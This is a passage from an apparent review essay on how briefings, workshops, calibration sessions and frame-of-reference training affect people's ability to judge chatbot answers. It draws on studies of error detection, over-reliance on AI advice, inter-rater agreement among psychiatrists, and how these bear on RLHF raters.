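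The most similar large experiment on finding errors involved weeks of practice. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, Fan and Chang (2026) randomly assigned 744 Chinese undergraduates to four ways of writing reports over four rounds, and 639 completed the study. One group evaluated full AI drafts against a rubric and revised them. A second wrote drafts for the AI to evaluate. A third wrote drafts for the AI to revise, then accepted or rejected each change and gave a reason. The fourth worked without AI. Afterwards, everyone examined the same AI-written report of about 1,200 words. The researchers had planted 12 errors in it: invented or misrepresented citations, faulty logic, and conclusions that did not follow from the data.

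Students who had practised on whole AI drafts found 61.2% of the 12 errors, while the other groups found between 50.8% and 52.5%. Students got credit for an error only if they explained what was wrong, and Fan and Chang adjusted for correct passages wrongly marked as errors, so the advantage is unlikely to come from simply marking more passages as wrong. The group that had accepted or rejected the AI's edits did no better than the group that had never used AI. This is discouraging for rating projects, where much of the work is also choosing between versions of a text. It suggests that doing many such tasks may not teach people to find errors unaided, though the groups' routines also differed in other ways.

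Students were told to evaluate, but in the group with whole drafts, 28% of prompts on average asked the AI to make the judgement for them. Students' satisfaction with their own work was unrelated to how many errors they found (a correlation of 0.015), so a developer could not use satisfaction to identify the raters who had learned something.

The experiment cannot show whether a short briefing works, because all four groups began with the same training on the rubric. It is also unclear whether the students count as non-experts, since they were writing coursework for their own degree. The experiment does suggest how much effort is involved, since four rounds of graded reports, each of 2,500 to 3,000 words, produced a gain of about one error in 12.

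Evidence on code tests training less directly. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in an introductory programming course in Auckland. When the AI wrote a correct program, the system usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug, which students had to fix. Students were more likely to edit the code directly, and their next attempt succeeded more often, when the bug was planted than when their own prompt had produced faulty code. However, the researchers had warned every student that the AI was likely to make mistakes, so there was no unwarned comparison group. Automatic tests also told students when a program had failed, whereas a rater usually has to work out whether anything is wrong.

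One randomised experiment trained people to give the preference ratings used in RLHF, though they rated routes through a simple computer game instead of text. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught raters one of two rules for choosing the better of two routes. One rule was to choose the route that had scored more points so far. The other was to choose the route with fewer bad decisions, taking into account where the player ended up. A detour that picks up two coins can win under the first rule but lose under the second if it leads away from the goal. Training consisted of an explanation, a detailed example and practice with feedback. Each group had only ten people, but each person rated 50 pairs.

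Both trained groups followed their rule significantly more closely than an untrained group did. When the researchers trained people in one game and tested them in another, only the points rule carried over. They suspect that people got tired from learning a new game while applying the decisions rule, which is harder to calculate. Following a rule more closely did not always make the ratings more useful. In the original game, reward models learned from raters trained on the decisions rule led to near-perfect play more often than those learned from untrained raters, but training on the points rule gave comparatively poor results.

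This shows that a tutorial can change RLHF ratings. But the raters knew how many points everything in the game was worth, so they could calculate the right answer. A non-expert has no similar formula for judging whether a legal argument is sound.

Measures lighter than training have mixed results. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings about AI errors have the weakest and least consistent effects, and that describing where a particular system fails looks more promising. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, warning people in advance about AI as a source did not significantly reduce their reliance on a false AI-written text, but correcting the specific falsehood did. Warnings can still make people more alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people told about possible errors later said they had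 noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those not told. However, their task was classifying samples, not reading AI answers.

Building a reflection step into the task may help more. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who used ChatGPT with such a step accepted 39.7% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 62.4% for students who used it freely. Both groups usually followed its correct recommendations, so the step seems to have improved students' judgement and not just made them more reluctant to accept recommendations. The result does not show that students would keep reflecting once the step was removed.

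### Longer preparation without a comparison group

Some research projects now prepare raters far more thoroughly than Clark and colleagues did. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), annotators received nine pages of instructions and practised on five difficult cases from each of three datasets. The researchers checked every practice answer, gave detailed feedback and assigned five more cases to anyone who made major mistakes. Training everyone took about two weeks. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), raters completed a tutorial on marking errors in AI text and a five-item test, and the researchers then invited 50 of 230 to continue. Neither project compared trained raters with untrained ones. The second project also screened its raters, as HelpSteer did.

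In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, a University of Chicago student project, Dunn looked for a step-by-step procedure that would stop people from accepting false claims. He drew on guides for fact-checkers and reference librarians and tried several procedures on examples he had designed to defeat them. He did not test any instruction on raters, and he left their training and screening for later work.

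His strictest procedure required the AI to cite several reputable sources and the evaluator to find another independently. It still passed the false claim that scientists had conclusively shown precognition, the paranormal ability to foresee events. An encyclopedia entry, a news article and books by academics all appeared to support the claim, partly because believers use the word "precognition" more than sceptics do, so their writing dominates the search results. A rater could follow such a briefing perfectly and still accept a false claim.

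## A short text and a two-hour workshop on how chatbots fail

Dunn did not test his procedures on people, but two school experiments have measured how people treat a chatbot's answers after a lesson on its failings. The first, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), used a text as the lesson. In it, 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school worked through eight mathematical puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four solutions were right and four were wrong, and the students had to decide whether to use each one.

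This task is closer to a rater's work than guessing who wrote a passage is. The solutions came from a real chatbot, and the researchers chose incorrect ones that looked trustworthy at first. The main difference is that the students had already learned the mathematics they needed, since the puzzles were meant for pupils four or five years younger. They could in principle check every solution, which a non-expert rating a legal answer often cannot do.

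All the students read an introduction to ChatGPT that listed its strengths. The researchers randomly chose some of them to read on. The longer text explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, that it invents references and that it can fail at simple mathematics and logic, with screenshots of real mistakes. It also warned that ChatGPT can sound expert when it is wrong, because it states falsehoods fluently and with great confidence, and that its mistakes are unpredictable, so a run of good answers is little reason to trust the next one. It ended with tips, such as asking the same question several times and checking facts elsewhere. On average, students spent 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction alone.

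### More right answers rejected

The table treats using ChatGPT's solution as accepting it. The last three columns are calculated from the group averages.

| Text | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only (17 students) | 80.9% | 55.9% | 62.5% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Introduction and failings (19 students) | 63.2% | 48.7% | 57.2% | 0.37 | −0.15 |

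Students who had read about ChatGPT's failings made slightly fewer false acceptances, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their false rejections nearly doubled, from 19.1% to 36.8%, a significant increase (p = .025). Their threshold for accepting a solution (c) rose, and their ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones (d′) fell by half.

A sample this small can only illustrate how a briefing might go wrong. Each student judged four right and four wrong solutions, and the results are compatible with any change in false acceptance from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Even if we treat every verdict as independent, the fall in d′ is little more than one standard error, while the rise in c is more than two. This is some evidence that the text made students more suspicious, but hardly any that it made them worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

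Puppart and Aru doubt that suspicion explains the result, because a general aversion to ChatGPT should have reduced false acceptances too. They have a point, since students accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, and they would have accepted only about 35% if the text had raised the threshold enough to produce the extra false rejections and left d′ unchanged. But with 19 students in the group, this gap is too small to rule out suspicion as the main cause.

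The text may also have failed to help because of its content. It listed mathematics and logic as weak points, but all eight solutions were about mathematics and logic, so nothing in it could help a student decide which four were wrong. The tips didn't help either, because students had only screenshots and couldn't ask the chatbot the same question twice.

Students could still have looked for mistakes in the reasoning, some of which were obvious. One solution gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams, yet 19 of the 36 students accepted its conclusion. Those who rejected a solution then had to choose from four other answers. Students rejected a wrong solution 69 times but then chose the correct answer only 22 times, when guessing would have given about 17. Some may have spotted the mistake, which is all a rater needs to do, but been unable to correct it. Others probably rejected the solution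 because of a vague doubt.

More time to think may not be a remedy, because slower students seem to have been more reluctant to accept any solution, right or wrong. Students who took longer over wrong solutions accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), which Puppart and Aru link to research tying over-reliance to fast thinking. But students who took longer over right solutions also rejected more of those (a correlation of 0.35). The text did not slow students down, as both groups took about a minute and a half to decide.

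Students who read the longer text felt they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. They did not report learning significantly more about its limitations, perhaps because they already knew them. Their confidence in their own answers was about the same as the other group's. If a developer had asked these students whether the briefing was useful, their answers would have been encouraging but misleading.

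Two features of the design complicate the comparison. The researchers excluded five students for reading the longer text in under 30 seconds. That rule could only remove people from the trained group, and it left the more diligent ones, whereas a rating project would include some raters who skim. The comparison group had read only praise of ChatGPT, which may have made them more willing than usual to accept its solutions. If so, some of the difference between the groups comes from the praise.

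### Why some warnings work

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel (2023) that reduced both false acceptance and false rejection. They also cite Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), in which a short warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data significantly reduced false acceptance. Both studies used simulated AI advice, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT's.

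A larger experiment than the Estonian one found almost no effect. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) asked 131 people to classify images with advice from what they believed was an AI. Some sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out from examples, and others separated photographs from AI-generated pictures. Everyone did the task first alone and then with advice. The advice was about 90% accurate at first, and its accuracy fell in steps to 45% before recovering.

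The researchers told all participants that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. They also told a randomly chosen group that these errors could be very obvious to humans, that human intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This group accepted wrong advice 44.2% of the time, compared with 46.0% for the others, and right advice 85.1% of the time, compared with 85.9%. Counting acceptance as the "yes" response, d′ was 1.19 with the instruction and 1.17 without it, and c was −0.45 and −0.49. These figures come from more than 28,000 verdicts, so a large overall effect is unlikely. The experiment used two tasks, each run both in a laboratory and online, and the instruction seemed to help in only one of these four versions.

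People noticed when the advice got worse. They reported trusting it less, and their trust did not recover when the advice improved. Yet they then performed as well with the advice as they had before it got worse, which suggests they went back to using it. A rater may likewise sincerely say they distrust a chatbot and still accept its answers.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports more encouraging results from three experiments. Participants played doctors and classified tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI was consistently wrong about one kind of sample. In the first experiment, one group was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The second and third used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table compares results from the part of the task with AI advice with those of the other two studies.

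| Briefing | Wrong advice followed without it | Wrong advice followed with it | Right advice rejected without it | Right advice rejected with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on ChatGPT's failings | 55.9% | 48.7% | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Instruction to be sceptical of image advice | 46.0% | 44.2% | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| "20% wrong", tissue samples | 29% | 13% | under 2% | under 2% |
| General warning, tissue samples | 30% | 17% | under 2% | under 2% |
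| Same warning, repeated experiment | 35% | 32% | under 2% | under 2% |

In the first two tissue experiments, the warning improved judgement with only a sentence or two, cutting false acceptances by around half without adding false rejections. The wording mattered somewhat. A third group in the first experiment was given the same fact as a statement that 80% of the recommendations were correct. That group followed 20% of the wrong recommendations, a rate between those of the other two groups and not significantly different from either.

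But the task was very easy. In the third experiment, people who worked without AI misclassified only 4% of the samples on which the AI misled others. A warned participant only had to look at the picture. People in Peters and Scharlau's experiments did less well when working alone, with a d′ of 0.95, or roughly two in three verdicts correct. A general warning can prompt people to use a skill they already have, but it doesn't give a non-expert the knowledge to judge whether a drug interaction is real.

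Having the skill isn't always enough either. In the third tissue experiment, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice, and people followed about a third of its wrong recommendations even though they could have seen the right answer. The warning seemed to help only after the AI was switched off. Unwarned participants then kept making more of the AI's mistakes than people who had never had its advice, while warned participants did not differ significantly from that group.

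A briefing can also help if it describes where errors are common and raters can recognise those cases. Suppose 20 of 100 medical answers are wrong, and an untrained rater accepts 80% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. The rater then reads that the chatbot often gets children's doses wrong. Twenty of the answers mention such a dose, and 15 of those are wrong. If the rater rejects all 20 and judges the other 80 as before, the expected number of correct verdicts rises from 74 to 77.5, and d′ rises from 0.84 to 1.82. If a general warning instead raised the rater's threshold for accepting answers to the same level without changing d′, the expected number of correct verdicts would fall to about 61.

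This rater is no better at assessing an individual answer. The rater's rule works because it matches the chatbot's faults, but it wrongly rejects five good answers and would do harm once the developer fixed the problem with children's doses. Still, the example may explain why Chiang and Yin's caution worked and the Estonian text did not. "Worse on unfamiliar data" at least picks out some cases, while "sometimes wrong about mathematics, unpredictably" can't separate one item from another when all of them are mathematical. Blanchard and colleagues' doubts about general warnings are consistent with this explanation.

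Timing may also matter. Peters and Scharlau gave their instruction only at the start, and they note that the disclaimer that reduced false acceptance in a study by Bo and colleagues (2024) stayed in view throughout the interaction. For a rating project, this would mean putting the reminder on the task screen instead of the first page of the guidelines. Raters would probably benefit less from general warnings than the people in these experiments, though, because finding wrong answers is often their job and they already know that some exist.

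Raters also need to know how good their own judgement is. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment with 249 people, found that those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on AI advice too little. A briefing that only describes the chatbot's weaknesses could make this worse by giving overconfident raters another reason to prefer their own wrong answers.

### Deciding what to ask

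One trial taught people to distinguish between kinds of question. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues recruited Australian adults without a university education who had used ChatGPT, and analysed the answers of 592. Some saw a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, some saw a set of images, and a control group saw neither. All then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT for help in several health situations, some riskier than others.

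Both lessons reduced people's intention to ask ChatGPT about the riskier situations. The average was about 3.1 out of 5 in the control group, 2.7 after the images and 2.4 after the animation. Intentions for the less risky situations did not change. The lessons also reduced trust in ChatGPT overall, but general suspicion would have lowered intentions for both kinds of situation, so people seem to have learned to tell the riskier situations from the less risky ones.

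Participants in the trial didn't judge any answers, and people may not act on their stated intentions. Still, raters could use a similar distinction to decide which tasks to skip. That might suit a project like NVIDIA's, but it would have helped little under Google's later rule for Gemini.

### A workshop with practice

The second school experiment gave pupils much more time and something to do. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop in a French middle school for pupils of about 13 to 15. The workshop began by explaining, much as the Estonian text did, how chatbots generate text, why they give wrong or incomplete answers, and why a fluent answer still needs checking.

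The class then discussed common problems in chatbot answers. In small groups, the pupils received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, and evaluated the result. If necessary, they rewrote the prompt or continued the conversation. This practice centred on discussion and revision, unlike tutorials in rating projects, which centre on gold items.

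Two days later, the pupils had 90 minutes for six science problems on subjects the workshop had not covered. A control group that had not attended the workshop did the same problems. For each problem, the pupils received a suggested prompt, which they could use or replace. Three of the prompts were well specified. The pupils did not know that the other three left out important information and were likely to produce a vague or incomplete answer. After reading the chatbot's answer, pupils judged whether it was correct, asked a follow-up question if they wished, and wrote a solution in their own words.

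| | Control group (40 pupils) | Workshop group (76 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a well-specified prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accepted a vague prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop group accepted significantly fewer vague prompts than the control group, while the difference for well-specified prompts was small and could be chance. This suggests that the workshop helped participants tell good prompts from vague ones, but the direct measure of that ability, d′, did not differ significantly between the groups (an average of 0.53 in the workshop group and 0.28 in the control group). Some of the change may therefore have occurred because participants were more reluctant to accept any prompt.

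Reluctance also did the trained pupils less harm. When pupils in the control group rejected a well-specified prompt, their solutions scored about four points lower out of 20 than when they accepted one. The workshop group's scores did not drop in this way, presumably because those pupils had practised writing a replacement. In the Estonian experiment, a student who rejected a correct solution from ChatGPT could no longer answer correctly, because the researchers had removed that solution from the remaining options. A rater who rejects a good answer usually cannot correct the mistake either.

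Pupils in both groups were more likely to call a chatbot's answer correct when it came from a well-specified prompt, but the difference was larger in the workshop group, which is the result that matters most for raters. Clerc and colleagues report an interaction odds ratio of 2.52. If a better prompt doubled the odds that an untrained pupil would call the answer correct, it would multiply a trained pupil's odds by about five. If the workshop had only made pupils equally more suspicious of every answer, the odds would have fallen by the same factor for both kinds of prompt, and the ratio would be 1. On the usual conversion, 2.52 corresponds to a gain of roughly half a unit of d′, which would be a sizeable improvement for a two-hour lesson.

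### What the pupils learned to detect

That gain may not be in the skill a rater needs. To protect the pupils' privacy, Clerc and colleagues did not record the conversations, so they could not check whether each answer was right. When they tested the prompts separately, vague ones reliably produced poor answers and well-specified ones good answers, so they used the type of prompt to estimate the quality of the answer each pupil saw.

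Poor answers to vague prompts are mostly too general or incomplete. Noticing these faults is useful, but a false answer can be specific and complete. The wrong answer about ibuprofen, for example, was direct and gave a reason.

Pupils could also have judged the answer without reading it closely, because the workshop had taught them to predict from the prompt whether the answer would be satisfactory. A pupil who noticed that a prompt was vague, used it anyway and then marked the answer as doubtful would count as a good judge of answers. Raters also see the user's prompt and can reasonably expect a vague prompt to get a vague answer, but this does not help them judge whether the answer to a clear medical question is true.

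The figures on correctness and follow-up questions also leave out all cases where pupils replaced the suggested prompt. Trained pupils replaced vague prompts more often, so the remaining cases may come from a different mix of pupils in each group. If the most alert trained pupils were excluded because they rewrote the prompt, the figures would understate the workshop's effect. The exclusions could also have made the figures overstate it, and the published results don't provide a way to tell.

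The workshop also didn't teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, which Clerc and colleagues left out of the study. Asking the same chatbot a follow-up question can bring out missing detail or expose a contradiction, and pupils in the workshop group who asked more follow-ups after vague prompts tended to write better solutions. But a chatbot that is wrong about a fact may repeat the mistake with more explanation, which could make a non-expert more confident in it.

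The pupils' opinions of their own abilities did not show who had learned. Their final scores had no relation to their answers to a questionnaire about AI, which covered how useful and reliable they found ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.01), or to their answers about how they monitor their own thinking (0.04). Fan and Chang found the same with students' satisfaction. To find out whether training has worked, a developer will have to test raters on gold items.

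### Assignment and absences

Clerc and colleagues could not assign pupils individually, so whole classes went to the workshop or the control group according to the timetable. The groups gave similar answers about AI beforehand, but the researchers did not measure ability in science. Pupils in the same class also share teachers and habits, so a class with a demanding science teacher might ask more follow-up questions even without the workshop. The analysis accounted for each pupil giving several answers but not for the grouping of pupils into classes, so the reported p-values are probably too low.

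Absences are another problem. Of the 162 pupils who initially took part, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, roughly a quarter of its attendees. The researchers excluded 19 more who had not finished all six problems. End-of-year timetabling caused the absences, which makes it less likely that the weaker or less interested pupils were the ones who stayed away. But if they were, this would have favoured the workshop, because the control group had only one session and could not lose pupils between sessions.

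The control pupils also had no alternative lesson. The workshop group may have tried harder after two hours with visiting researchers, or learned what the researchers hoped to see. This matters because the test followed almost the same routine as the practice, with a suggested prompt, an answer to evaluate and a chance to continue. The pupils used that routine on new subjects two days later, but it is unknown whether they could use it on a differently arranged task or after a month.

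### Information and practice

The two school experiments might suggest, but cannot establish, that reading about failures makes people suspicious and that practice makes them discerning, because too much else differed between them. The workshop lasted nearly 30 times as long as the Estonian students spent reading. It also included a briefing, so two hours of explanation without exercises might have worked as well.

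The students in Estonia also couldn't follow the text's advice to ask again in different words, because they had only screenshots. The French pupils had a working chatbot and could rephrase their questions. The text might have helped more if the Estonian students had been able to do the same. Raters usually judge a fixed answer, like the screenshots, but many can search the web, which neither experiment tested.

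The experiments also used different measures. The Estonian one counted verdicts on solutions that were definitely right or wrong, while the French one inferred the quality of answers from the prompts that produced them. The workshop might not have helped people with the Estonian puzzles. Neither experiment varied how expert an answer sounded while keeping its content the same, so neither can show whether its lesson reduced deference to expert-sounding language.

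Comparisons within one experiment are more informative, and one by Clark and colleagues gives some support for practice. Their training with examples significantly raised accuracy on GPT-3 text, while their written instructions did not. A fair comparison on technical answers would also need the text and the practice to take the same amount of time, and it would need far more people than the Estonian experiment had. If each person judged eight answers, detecting a difference in d′ as large as the one between the two Estonian groups would take about 210 people for every two groups compared, or fewer if each person judged more answers.

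## Calibration sessions for raters of chatbot answers

The purpose of a calibration session is to get a group of raters to use a scale in the same way, so that an answer's score does not depend on who rated it. This is narrower than the purpose of lessons on how chatbots fail, which are meant to improve each person's judgement.

A session usually has four steps. Raters first score the same few answers alone, because anyone who hears a colleague's score may drift towards it. They then compare scores and explain the differences. Next they agree on how to read the scale, for instance that an answer with one harmless error can earn at most four points out of five. Finally they score a new batch alone, as a pilot. They return to the discussion if their agreement falls short of a target, and otherwise begin the real rating.

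For *EduIllustrate*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared 20 raters in roughly this way to score AI-generated text and diagrams explaining school problems. Fifteen were graduate students in science and engineering, and five were doctoral students in education. For each of seven qualities, such as logical coherence and diagram layout, the researchers showed the raters a good and a bad example, and the raters discussed borderline cases. The raters then scored five more explanations as a pilot, and anyone who agreed too little with the group received extra feedback. Agreement in the pilot passed 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, the measure Clark and colleagues used for GPT-3 text.

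In the real scoring of 30 explanations, alpha was 0.84 for logical coherence but only 0.32 for layout and 0.30 for visual consistency. The training had emphasized the last two most because they were the most subjective. Agreement on them was still low, though without an untrained group we can't know whether it would have been even lower without the training. The pilot's figure of 0.60 did little to reveal this weakness. It came from only five items, too few for a stable figure, and if it was an average over all seven qualities, strong agreement on some could have hidden weak agreement on others.

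Giving extra feedback to a rater who disagrees with the others is risky when raters judge facts. Suppose 20 non-experts compare the two answers about ibuprofen. If 19 prefer the fluent wrong answer and one knows better, the one who is right would be singled out for correction. Bi and colleagues avoided this risk by not asking raters about correctness, since each problem had a known solution.

### What agreement figures measure

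Raters can agree often without paying attention to the answers. If two raters each accept 90% of answers at random, they will both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Chance-corrected measures divide the raters' agreement above that figure by the maximum possible agreement above it. If two raters each accept 90% of answers and agree on 85%, their agreement is 3 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a score of about 0.17.

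For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or random error. The ICC can be low even when raters give similar scores, if the answers are much alike. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 21 AI-generated plans for cancer research on a seven-point scale. Their overall scores differed by only 0.67 points on average, yet the ICC was −0.15, because the differences between the plans were small compared with the differences between the experts.

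None of these agreement measures depends on whether the raters' judgments are correct. Suppose three raters judge 20 answers, 10 right and 10 wrong. All three accept the same 18 and reject the same two wrong ones. Their agreement is perfect, with or without a correction for chance, but they have judged only 12 of the 20 correctly. Three other raters who each judge 80% correctly, and who make their mistakes independently and equally often on right and wrong answers, would be more accurate but would agree less often.

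| | Same 18 answers accepted | Independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between any two raters | 100% | 68% |
| Agreement corrected for chance | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy of each rater | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the majority verdict | 60% | 90% |

A project with an agreement target of 0.60 would approve the first group and send the second back for more discussion. That discussion could easily do harm, because if one confident rater persuades the other two that a technical explanation sounds right, agreement rises but the majority can no longer outvote that rater's mistakes.

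Low agreement is a clearer sign of error. If an answer has a correct score, raters who score it very differently can't all be right. In mental health, it isn't always clear whether an answer has a correct score.

### Three psychiatrists after a 90-minute session

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how closely experts agree about chatbot answers after calibration. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales, discussing what each score meant, rating practice examples, and talking through differences in their ratings. Each then rated 360 responses from four chatbots to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and drinking. They scored every response from one to five on eight factors, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

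By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. All eight factors fell below that for a single rater, and averaging the three ratings still left most of them only fair:

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
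| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Even correctness, which the rubric defined partly by clinical evidence and verifiable facts, did badly.

The three psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes could be most dangerous. Jafari and colleagues measured the average distance between each rating and the mean of the three psychiatrists' ratings. It was 0.60 points for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.57 for self-harm. It was lowest, at 0.46, for responses to people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap in disagreement between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but not huge. For comparison, if two psychiatrists always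 gave the same score and the third always differed by one point, the average distance would be 0.44.

Much of the disagreement had a consistent direction. Psychiatrist A gave higher scores than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and lower ones in 15%. The gap was widest on boundaries, or how clearly a chatbot states its limits and recommends professional help. A averaged 3.8 on boundaries, while C averaged 2.1 and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2.

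This difference in strictness can explain the negative alpha. If A gave every response a 4 and C gave every response a 2, they would never agree, but two scores drawn at random from their combined scores would match about half the time. Their agreement would be worse than chance even though neither had ranked any response above another.

### Different frameworks or an unclear scale

After the rating, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally gave good ratings to responses that avoided direct harm. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought a safe but cold response could drive someone away. C looked for cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only when a chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional.

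Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they held different but reasonable clinical philosophies. The researchers doubt that more calibration would help, because long discussion might lead raters to conform rather than judge independently, and there may be no correct answer to find. They recommend asking experts to state their framework before rating, and treating strong disagreement as a sign that a response needs closer human review.

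The interviews support this explanation, but people can also invent a philosophy afterwards to justify their scores. The rubric may be a simpler cause of some of the disagreement. For boundaries, it described a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted". A response that suggests seeing a therapist, doesn't attempt a diagnosis and never mentions being an AI matches half of each description, so A could reasonably give it a 4 and C a 2. The group could have settled this by adding a rule, such as a maximum score of 3 for responses without a role statement.

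Jafari and colleagues may also have misread rater C's scores on the harm scales. They interpret C's high averages, 4.73 and 4.78, as meaning that C saw the most potential harm. But the rubric, which was displayed on the rating screen, gave five points for a response with no foreseeable harm. If C followed it, C thought the responses were safer than the other two raters did, and the description of C's framework needs to change.

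A clearer rule would not have changed anyone's mind about what chatbots should do, but raters can apply a rule they disagree with. Their scores then show how well a response meets the developer's standard. A developer who wants the psychiatrists' own professional judgement would not get it from those scores.

A longer session might have achieved more. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, cite studies in which people learning to rate motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, received 39 to 40 hours of instruction and practice, about 26 times as long as the psychiatrists' session. Agreement on some qualities was still only fair. Kiuchi and colleagues judged that training a team like this for every study would be hard to sustain. They held no formal calibration exercise for their own 15 counselling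 experts, and averaged eight to ten separate ratings of each AI-generated conversation.

The psychiatrist study shows that experts can still give very different ratings after a calibration session. It doesn't show whether the session helped, because no psychiatrists rated the responses without attending it. Three people are also too few to represent a profession.

It shows even less about non-experts. The psychiatrists disagreed partly about values, but they had the relevant knowledge, which a non-expert checking a drug dose lacks. Non-experts have no competing clinical training, so they might agree more than the psychiatrists did without being more accurate.

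In Yao and colleagues' study, four reviewers with some medical background but no specialist knowledge rated the AI-generated plans alongside the two experts. When one of the AI models, Kimi K2.6, had access to a package of research instructions, the non-specialists' quality score rose by 1.68 points out of seven, while the experts' score did not change. Yao and colleagues suggest that the package made the plans more readable and better organised without fixing the flaws that experts noticed. The comparison rests on only three plans, so the difference may be due to chance. But if the non-specialists had calibrated their scores with one another, they would not have learned from the discussion that they were rewarding presentation.

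### Practising against expert scores

Frame-of-reference training, which organisational psychologists developed for people who assess employees, addresses this weakness. The trainer explains each quality and describes what good and bad performance look like. Participants rate a practice performance, often on video, and compare their scores. The trainer then tells them what score experts gave and why. The method resembles a calibration session, but the group cannot settle on its own answer because the experts' score serves as the reference, as in a group tutorial with gold items.

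In *Rater training for performance appraisal*, Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) reviewed four kinds of training: teaching raters to apply a common standard (frame-of-reference training), warning them about common errors, teaching them the qualities to be rated, and teaching them to observe behaviour. They assessed accuracy separately from habits such as leniency or letting one general impression influence every score. The distinction matters because, in earlier experiments, warnings about rating errors had reduced such habits but had almost no effect on accuracy. Similarly, general warnings about chatbots can make raters more suspicious without improving their judgement.

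*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated an earlier review with more than four times as many studies and found that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. One of the largest gains was in differential accuracy, which is high when raters' scores rise and fall with the experts' scores across the people being rated. Becoming stricter with everyone would not produce this gain, so the training seems to help raters tell better performance from worse, not just change how strict they are.

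Practice and feedback may account for most of the benefit of rater training. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) tested the parts of the training separately against a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice ratings made raters more accurate, and feedback on those ratings increased the benefit. Instruction made raters agree more with one another but did not add to their accuracy. Practice items also helped in Clark and colleagues' experiment.

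The method does not always work. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees stitching and tying knots. The training had no significant effect on how well any of the four assessment forms worked. The surgeons may already have shared a standard, or the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

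Calibration sessions would probably help non-experts most with qualities they can already recognize and only need to learn how to score. In many of these experiments, students watched a manager talk to an employee. Anyone can notice whether the manager asked for the employee's view, and the training teaches how much credit to give for it. Raters could similarly learn what counts as a clear explanation or an adequate disclaimer. But knowing how many points to deduct for a wrong dose doesn't help a rater who can't tell that the dose is wrong.

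The method also depends on experts agreeing on the target scores. A trainer would have had to choose between psychiatrist A's and psychiatrist C's scores on boundaries.

### Answers with known errors

If non-expert raters choose practice answers from a chatbot's ordinary output and decide the verdicts among themselves, they can learn only about mistakes that at least one of them can spot. To practise finding other mistakes, they need gold items, which are answers with a record of what is wrong and where. Preparing gold items takes much of the expert time that the developer hoped to save by using non-experts, but many raters can use the same items.

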